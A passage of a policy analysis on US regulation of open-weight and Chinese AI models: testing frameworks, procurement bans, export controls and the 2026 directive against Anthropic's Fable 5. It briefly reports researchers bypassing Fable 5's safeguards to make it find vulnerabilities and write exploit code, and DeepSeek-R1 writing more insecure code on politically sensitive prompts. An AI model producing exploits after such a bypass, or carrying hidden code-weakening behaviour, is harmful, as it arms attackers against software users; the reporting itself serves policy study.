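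Federal support for American open models has since been uneven. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A month earlier the White House had published a national security technology strategy that named 15 critical areas. The strategy's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software development, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The omission may mean little, because the White House called its lists incomplete and still has to produce a separate plan for AI.

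### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order prohibits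 any mandatory licence or preclearance.

Officials finished the framework for this testing by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The public knows about them only through people who spoke to reporters. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills and exempts open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO the same (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

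The scheme is voluntary, but companies are under pressure to take part. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest models until the framework was ready, and two versions of Anthropic's Mythos had already been shut down. Companies that fear the government's reaction will probably submit their models even if no law requires it.

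Secrecy prevents developers from tuning a model to the tests, but it also makes the framework a poor basis for an agreement with the EU. European officials can't adopt a classified threshold, and even American developers and the White House may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. The US and the EU could publish the kinds of skill they test and the score that triggers a review, while keeping the test questions private.

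### Whether American open models should be exempt

The exemption fits the administration's wish to manage security risks without regulating so heavily that the US loses the AI race to China. Dahlkamp and colleagues add that open models don't yet match the best closed American ones. American open models are also well behind the best Chinese open models on the November ranking. An attacker who can already download Moonshot's model would probably gain little from a weaker American one, although the ranking measures general ability, not hacking ability.

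The argument against the exemption is that a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open model afterwards. The order's window would be long enough for such a review, since CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, which would leave about a week to act on the result. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, stressed that open models become much more dangerous as they become more capable. It expected that they would soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's agents carried out against Hugging Face.

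Under the exemption, a company with a closed model near the threshold could also avoid the review by publishing the weights, which would make the model harder to control. And American diplomats would have trouble asking Moonshot or Z.ai to accept tests before release while Nvidia is excused from them.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that exempt models might still face review if they achieve a breakthrough in capability, citing people familiar with the matter. That would be better than a blanket exemption if developers knew what counted as a breakthrough. A joint standard could use the same test for review as for a waiting period, and require review only for models that would add a dangerous skill to what people can already download. Today this would spare most American open developers, and it would treat Chinese and European developers the same way.

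### Three tools that could carry a standard

Several existing powers could give a testing standard some force without a new act of Congress.

| Tool | Authority | Who must comply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | The institute's founding statute | Nobody, until a contract or rule adopts them | An order from the commerce secretary and a budget for regular tests |
| Procurement orders | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal agencies and their contractors | A test of the model; the orders name suppliers |
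| ICTS restrictions | Executive Order 13873, under emergency-powers law | Companies in the US that deal with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries | A published finding about AI models, and any power over American or European ones |

### NIST guidelines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can write guidelines for testing models but can't make anyone follow them. One of its publications, SP 800-171, became binding through Pentagon contracts. NIST issued it in 2015 as guidance for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers. The Pentagon then required its contractors to follow it by the end of 2017 and to pass the requirement on to any subcontractor that handled such information. A company that ignored it could lose its contract.

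The former State Department official writing in Just Security expects model tests to spread the same way. Cloud providers and large business customers would adopt them first, to satisfy clients and auditors, and federal purchasers would adopt them later. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of models, including Chinese ones.

The hosts could do much better. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. But it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open Chinese ones, and it leaves the risk assessment to the customer.

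Because GLM-5.3's weights are open, a host can have the model tested without Z.ai's permission, so a contract could require test results even if Z.ai refused to cooperate. But the article's proposed tests mostly protect buyers, for example by checking whether outsiders can hijack a model or whether it contains a hidden backdoor. To address misuse as well, the guidelines would have to include tests of modified models.

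SP 800-171 also shows the risk of relying on self-reporting. For years most contractors vouched for their own compliance, and the Pentagon began phasing certification requirements into its contracts only in November 2025. A standard for AI models could avoid that delay by requiring outside tests from the start, at least for the few models above the threshold. Even with certification, contract requirements would apply only when someone buys or uses a model, which may be months after the weights went online.

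### Procurement orders

The 2018 supply-chain law grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law created an interagency council that investigates suppliers and recommends "exclusion" (agencies may not buy the product) or "removal" (they must take it out). The first public order, issued in September 2025 against the Swiss software company Acronis, barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to the agencies concerned under new or modified contracts (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). So the law can reach European suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

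The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the law against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public that October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with third-party products built on "DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days from the order to request an exception, for instance to protect a critical function, and CISA would decide whether to grant it. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

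Most of the risks listed in the order come from DeepSeek's own service. DHS worries that the company collects personal data, that its servers are in China, and that Chinese authorities can demand access to them. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would avoid all three risks. DHS also writes that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is a reason to be careful with a downloaded copy, but it describes a possibility, not a test result.

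The order does not restrict private use (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also does not cover national security systems, though the Department of War and some other agencies have barred Chinese models from government systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. It names only DeepSeek, so it does not apply to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are stronger than DeepSeek's models on the November ranking or in CAISI's cyber tests. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

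A ban by nationality would be easy to write and require no testing, but it wouldn't help the government learn whether an American or French model was safe to use. The government could instead add a testing clause to Part 40 of the federal procurement rules, where the GSA, its main purchasing agency, lists the bans on TikTok and certain Chinese telecoms equipment. An agency would then accept any model, from any country, that had passed the agreed tests.

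The clause would need to define how much of a model a product must contain before the rule applies. An older ban on Chinese telecoms equipment, which the America First Policy Institute lists among the available legal authorities, covers equipment that is a "substantial or essential component" of a system. Similar wording would cover a coding assistant that runs on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, but not a contractor's accounting software that contains a few lines of code written by a Chinese model.

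### ICTS restrictions

The Commerce Department's ICTS powers extend beyond government purchases to private transactions in information and communications technology. The department can restrict these transactions if a supplier's ties to a foreign adversary create an unacceptable risk. The Just Security article argues that the department could use these powers to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

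The Kaspersky case is one pattern for restricting an openly released model. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the company's antivirus software because Russia can legally compel the company to help its intelligence services and the software has deep access to users' computers. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. The same approach would mean naming a developer, such as Moonshot, in a prohibition on the basis of ties to Chinese security services.

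But Kaspersky's software depended on updates. Once the company could no longer send them to American customers, the software gradually became useless against new viruses. A downloaded model works just as well without updates, so cutting off Moonshot would leave every existing copy running. The ban would have to apply to hosts, and it would do the most damage to the companies that openly obeyed it.

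The other pattern is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025. In that rule, the department prohibited a defined category of technology, including the software that links cars to outside networks, if the supplier was subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Car makers and importers have to declare that they comply, which means checking their suppliers. A similar rule for AI models could use test results to decide which models and uses to restrict. For example, it could leave a restaurant chatbot unrestricted but bar a poorly tested model from a power plant's control room.

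The vehicle rule's exemption for open-source software would need careful rewriting in a rule for AI models. It applies to software whose complete human-readable source code is public, unless a company has modified the code for its own products without sharing the result. Openly released models would probably not qualify, because people cannot read weights as they can source code, and most developers withhold the training code. But if a drafter only replaced "source code" with "weights", the exemption would exclude the models that the new rule was meant to cover.

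After the launch of Kimi K3, the administration also revived earlier ideas for discouraging the use of Chinese models, including a draft executive order that would hold American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). In November 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of such models. Disclosure would cause less disruption, but on its own it would show customers only where a model came from. The Just Security article calls such labels meaningless without public test results. That is a little harsh, since a label would at least help a company find its copies of a model after someone discovers a flaw.

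### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their staff requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also studied the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the staff examined the models' origins, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and whether American companies have affordable alternatives.

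The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. They also concluded that these models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. In a possible example described by Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A standard coding test wouldn't contain such prompts. A bank would want to know about this effect even though the finding doesn't show that anyone planned it.

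Three companies are too few to show how common Chinese models are, and the committees rely on other people's tests for the most serious cyber claims. Their comparison with Huawei is also only partly right. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace telecoms equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The committees argue, correctly, that models will be harder to trace than equipment, and that replacing them can take months. But replacing a model should often cost less than replacing equipment, because a company that reaches a model through a standard interface can switch to another without replacing hardware. Companies that have fine-tuned a model and built their products around it would have more work.

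The committees sort their recommendations into five groups:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models companies are running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit distillation
- set durable rules and work with allies

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. They include a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairs also asked Trump to give American open developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use those developers' products.

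The recommendations on allies matter most to a European negotiator, but the committees cover them and the durable rules together in only about one of roughly twelve pages. Some of the other proposals also depend on allies. An American bank can't complete a bill of materials if its German software supplier doesn't say which model it uses. A common format for bills of materials would be a modest first agreement that the EU could accept without endorsing the committees' view of China. Evaluations would be almost as easy to share. The ban on Chinese models would be much harder to agree on, particularly since European companies can't read the classified annex that contains part of the evidence.

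None of this is binding yet, because a committee report has no legal force of its own. It can, however, lead to a bill or put pressure on an agency.

### Free speech and published code

Any American rule against publishing model weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that code was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

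No court appears to have settled how the First Amendment's protection of code applies to model weights. Developers have a weaker case than programmers, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's answers closely resemble speech. Drafters should therefore assume that weights get some protection and write a rule that could survive a challenge if they do. A temporary delay on releasing models that score above a set threshold on tests of hacking skill would have a reasonable chance under *Corley*, because it concerns what the model can do and lasts no longer than necessary.

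A rule about a model's opinions would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. An article in Just Security proposes that the standard measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as security flaws. Requiring models to pass the ideological test before release would restrict speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. The government has more freedom when it chooses products for its own use, so a test of political bias could go into a procurement rule but should not go into a rule on release.

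A Chinese company that publishes from abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to receive or repost its model can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download Kimi K3.1 Pro could make a similar argument, and the more the government stressed the model's propaganda, the more closely the case would resemble *Lamont*.

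### The exemption for informational materials

The ICTS powers have another weak point. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but excludes "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. Congress added this exclusion in 1988 and widened it in 1994 so that sanctions would not cut Americans off from foreign books and ideas.

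In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to ban transactions with the Chinese video app TikTok under the same law. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because of this exclusion, since users exchange informational materials on the app. Moonshot's American hosts could argue that a free file of weights is also informational material, like a reference book. The government would reply that a model is a working tool, more like Kaspersky's software. Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome may depend on whether the rule covers the file itself or a commercial hosting service, which is legally safer to restrict.

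Congress can avoid the problem by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because the app could pass data on a vast number of Americans to China. The same reasoning could support a law against Chinese APIs. It doesn't apply well to an open model run on an American server, because the model sends no data to its developer. For a law on downloaded weights, Congress would need evidence of a different danger, such as hacking ability or hidden vulnerabilities. The most obvious source of that evidence is published test results.

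### California and New York

States have gone further than Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June 2026 that California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also report on it, including their assessment of catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

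The law has no exemption for open models. Making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so uploading a model to Hugging Face triggers the same report as launching a new app. The law's provisions on protecting weights from theft, like those in the EU's Code of Practice, cover only unreleased weights.

However, the compute threshold is ten times the EU's. By the rough estimates used earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro is at about a seventh of the threshold and GLM-5.3 at about a thirtieth, so the strongest open models would probably be exempt. Even if they were covered, it is unclear how California would collect a fine from a company in Beijing. The law would apply mainly to a large American company that published a frontier model.

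New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, after amendments that brought it closer. It is due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Together the two laws come close to a national rule for the biggest American developers, who are unlikely to write a different safety framework for other states.

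The federal government may still override state laws on frontier models. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, though that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not frontier models. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws, but pre-emption of the frontier laws was still only a proposal at that point.

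A federal law that replaced the state laws wouldn't necessarily set back a transatlantic standard. The EU can't easily negotiate with two states, and Congress could lower the compute threshold or add one based on capability. The danger is that a federal law would remove the state duties without replacing them with equivalent ones. Drafters could make published frameworks and incident reports the minimum requirement, since the largest American developers already have to prepare them for California.

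### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Most of these tools restrict models, but the US also wants more American ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, October 2026) proposes offering laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for open releases. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. A laboratory that claimed this "safe harbour" would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

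The three think that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. A schedule would help, and it need not include the newest models. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, so an American laboratory could release a model about that old and still compete with Moonshot, while adding less to what an attacker could already download. If it waited 18 months, few businesses would be interested.

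The proposal would protect developers from antitrust claims, but not from liability for harm. A hospital harmed by a published model could still sue the developer under ordinary law, with whatever chance of success it has today. This weakens the objection that a company has less reason to spend money on preventing damage if it can't be sued for it.

The release schedule threatens careful testing more than the safe harbour does. A laboratory that would lose its antitrust protection if it missed a release date has a strong reason to want a quick pass, and evaluators who want to be hired again may give it one. Competitors could also weaken testing by agreeing on tests that all of them could pass easily. Congress could reduce both problems by having CAISI choose the evaluators, and by letting a laboratory keep its protection when a bad result delays a release. It could also limit the safe harbour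 to sharing information about attacks and defences, so that agreements on prices or release dates stayed illegal.

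## What export controls can and cannot do

Unlike the ICTS rules, which restrict foreign technology entering the United States, export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to share them with foreigners at home. Exporters comply by refusing to supply some customers, but the developer of an openly released model can no longer do that once the weights are public.

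### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute governing exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can control an item because of what it is, such as a chip above a certain speed, and list it under a numbered category. It can also control who receives an item. The main example is the Entity List, which names individuals and companies subject to licensing requirements (Steinfeld, 2025).

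A transfer can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas has exported them to India.

BIS can also privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing broader public rules.

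The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets a common list of controlled items, but national authorities grant the licences. Putting controlled software online for people outside the EU counts as an export. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a French company could show a controlled file to an American engineer in Paris without an export licence. A member state can also control an unlisted item for reasons of public security.

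### Why published files fall outside

The US regulations don't apply to most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because requiring a licence to send a file to Germany protects nothing if people there can already download it.

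The EU regulation similarly excludes technology and software "in the public domain", which again means available without restrictions on further distribution. Copyright does not count as such a restriction.

GLM-5.2, with its MIT licence, clearly meets both tests. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 are less clear cases because their licences attach conditions to passing the model on, though a court might well regard these as commercial terms. A model that only approved researchers can download is not published. Governments could therefore apply export controls to the restricted tier that Özcan and colleagues propose, but not to a full release.

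US and EU export controls seem to treat publishing differently. Under the US rules, a developer can generally exempt a file by making it public. In 2012 the Dutch government, applying EU law, made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The findings were not yet in the public domain, so sending them to an American journal counted as an export. A Dutch court agreed in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds.

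By the same reasoning, a European developer could need a licence before uploading weights if the EU put weights on its export control list. The 2025 update did not include them. The EU takes most of its entries from international arrangements. The most relevant of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus among its 42 members, which include Russia.

The US could narrow its export-control exclusion for published material without anyone else's agreement, and it has done so before. Its regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine can use directly to make the frame of a gun. The rule on gun files is the closer precedent for model weights because it covers files that work as tools. But US rules bind only people within reach of American law, and most of the leading open developers are in China.

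### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created the first export control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country.

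One of the rule's several exceptions let companies based in the US and certain allied countries send closed weights to most destinations without applying for a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

BIS exempted open weights regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Its reason, as quoted in the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", wording that left it room to change its mind.

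BIS also exempted closed weights from the licence requirement if the model was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. The exemption makes sense because a foreign government gains little by obtaining closed weights that are worse than a free download. But it also meant that a developer in Beijing could loosen an American control by releasing the weights of a better model. If the rule had been in force in November 2026, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have removed the licence requirement for every less powerful closed model. A standard that judges new releases against what people can already download has the same weakness, which is another reason to fix the baseline for a set period.

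The rule had had little time to take effect when BIS announced, on 13 May 2025, that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, no developer needs a licence under it. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models.

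### The directive against Anthropic

Ten months later, the same administration imposed export controls on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

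On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreigners inside the US and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

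The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws.

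*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company later tested on the same material could produce the same attack demonstration. These models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's openly released K2 generation. If that is right, the directive cut off access to a skill that people could also get by downloading a Chinese model.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

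The second ground fits the directive poorly. That ground concerns particular countries and uses, but the ban applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for its concern, but calls the ban's worldwide reach unprecedented. Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but could never obtain a copy of it.

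On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first, presumably because its users were few and known. On the same day, another developer said that at the government's request it would release its new models first to a small group of partners.

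The remaining controls ended on 30 June, when Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

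### The security case for the directive

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. After one bypass worked, officials could not rule out that others would expose the rest of the model's abilities. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid might have done lasting damage, while the pause lasted 18 days and ended with a repair.

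In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis adds that the EU has long promoted the same safety reasoning and that its authorities would have come under pressure to act on a similar warning. He also finds no other US legal power that would have worked as fast. The US government has no power to recall AI software, and the emergency-powers law applies only to threats that come at least largely from abroad.

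The evidence has since weakened. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic's tests support that view, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. A short pause may still have been sensible given what officials knew that Friday. A secret order with no stated test for lifting it is harder to defend. The result for Kimi K2.7 suggests one such test, which is whether the model gave attackers anything they could not already download.

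The government could act at all only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

### Why treating access as an export was new

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, cited by Mayer Brown, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export. Industry has relied on these opinions, and they remain on the BIS website. Under them, a foreign customer can use a program on an American server as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. The same seems to apply to someone who uses a model through an API, since that person never receives the weights.

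The deemed-export rule has the same limit, because it covers only the "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, since it reveals nothing. The government's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out source code from a compiled program. Engineers can sometimes do this, slowly and imperfectly, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover compiled programs.

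Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that BIS might control. Openness changes the answer for each.

| What BIS might control | Closed model on the developer's servers | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Fits the law best, but affects foreign staff and not ordinary users | Outside the rules once public |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Users generate the answers on their own machines |
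| Any access to the model | New, and untested in court | Nobody can cut it off |

A lawsuit could have settled whether access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore never ruled on the question, and BIS can try the same theory again.

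Congress could also settle the question through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to any item under its regulations. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power.

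The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). At the end of July the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

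By mid-November, the Commerce Department had issued a new rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). If the rule rests on the 2018 Act as it stood in July, a cloud company could challenge it by citing BIS's own three opinions.

### Where controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The candidates are the moment before a model is published, the supply of chips, rented computing power and the companies on the Entity List.

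BIS could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights that pass a set level of dangerous capability. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. That would be much clearer than a private letter. But BIS would also have to amend the exclusion for published software, because a developer could otherwise escape the control by uploading the weights.

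Such a licence would invite a free-speech challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech, partly because officials had no firm deadline and courts had little say. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the opinion is not binding. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. In practice, officials would need to decide by a short deadline, and developers would need quick access to a judge.

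Chips are the one point where American controls clearly reach Chinese developers before they publish a model. However, training a model does not take a large number of them. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. A rough estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, that would take about 12 million chip-hours, or some 8,000 chips for two months. To prevent a training run of that size, controls would have to stop a large company from buying, smuggling or renting a few thousand chips. They are more likely to limit how many experiments the company can do before the final run.

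Governments get a second chance to stop the same training run if the developer rents computing power. A cloud company knows who its customer is and how many chips the job uses, though not always what the job is for. Many of the relevant data centres are in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, so governments there matter as much as the EU does. A joint standard for identity checks on very large computing jobs could give European data centres one procedure to follow, whichever government wanted the information.

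The Entity List restricts what can be exported to the developer itself. The US added Z.ai in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. An American would probably need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished software, but doesn't need one to download GLM-5.3, because downloading it exports nothing. Z.ai has released both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since its listing. The listing may have slowed the company, but it did not stop it from producing the most cyber-capable open model that CAISI had tested by September 2026.

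### Whether chip controls slow open developers

There is little evidence that the controls hurt the companies they target. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's efficient design also looks like a response to scarce chips, although any company has reason to save on computing.

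DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it may seem. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), the company reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips that it had stockpiled before the controls of October 2022. For V3 it used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls and could sell to China until the US banned their sale in October 2023. Neither model therefore shows what a Chinese developer can do when the controls fully apply.

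The average lag behind closed models, which Epoch AI puts at four months, doesn't show whether export controls work either. It would be compatible with controls that achieve nothing, or with controls that extend a lead of one month to four. Policy has also been too inconsistent for a clean test. Christakis quotes a former US official who called it "absurd" that Washington allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China while keeping Canadians from using Fable 5. Congress, however, has been pushing for tighter controls on China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill.

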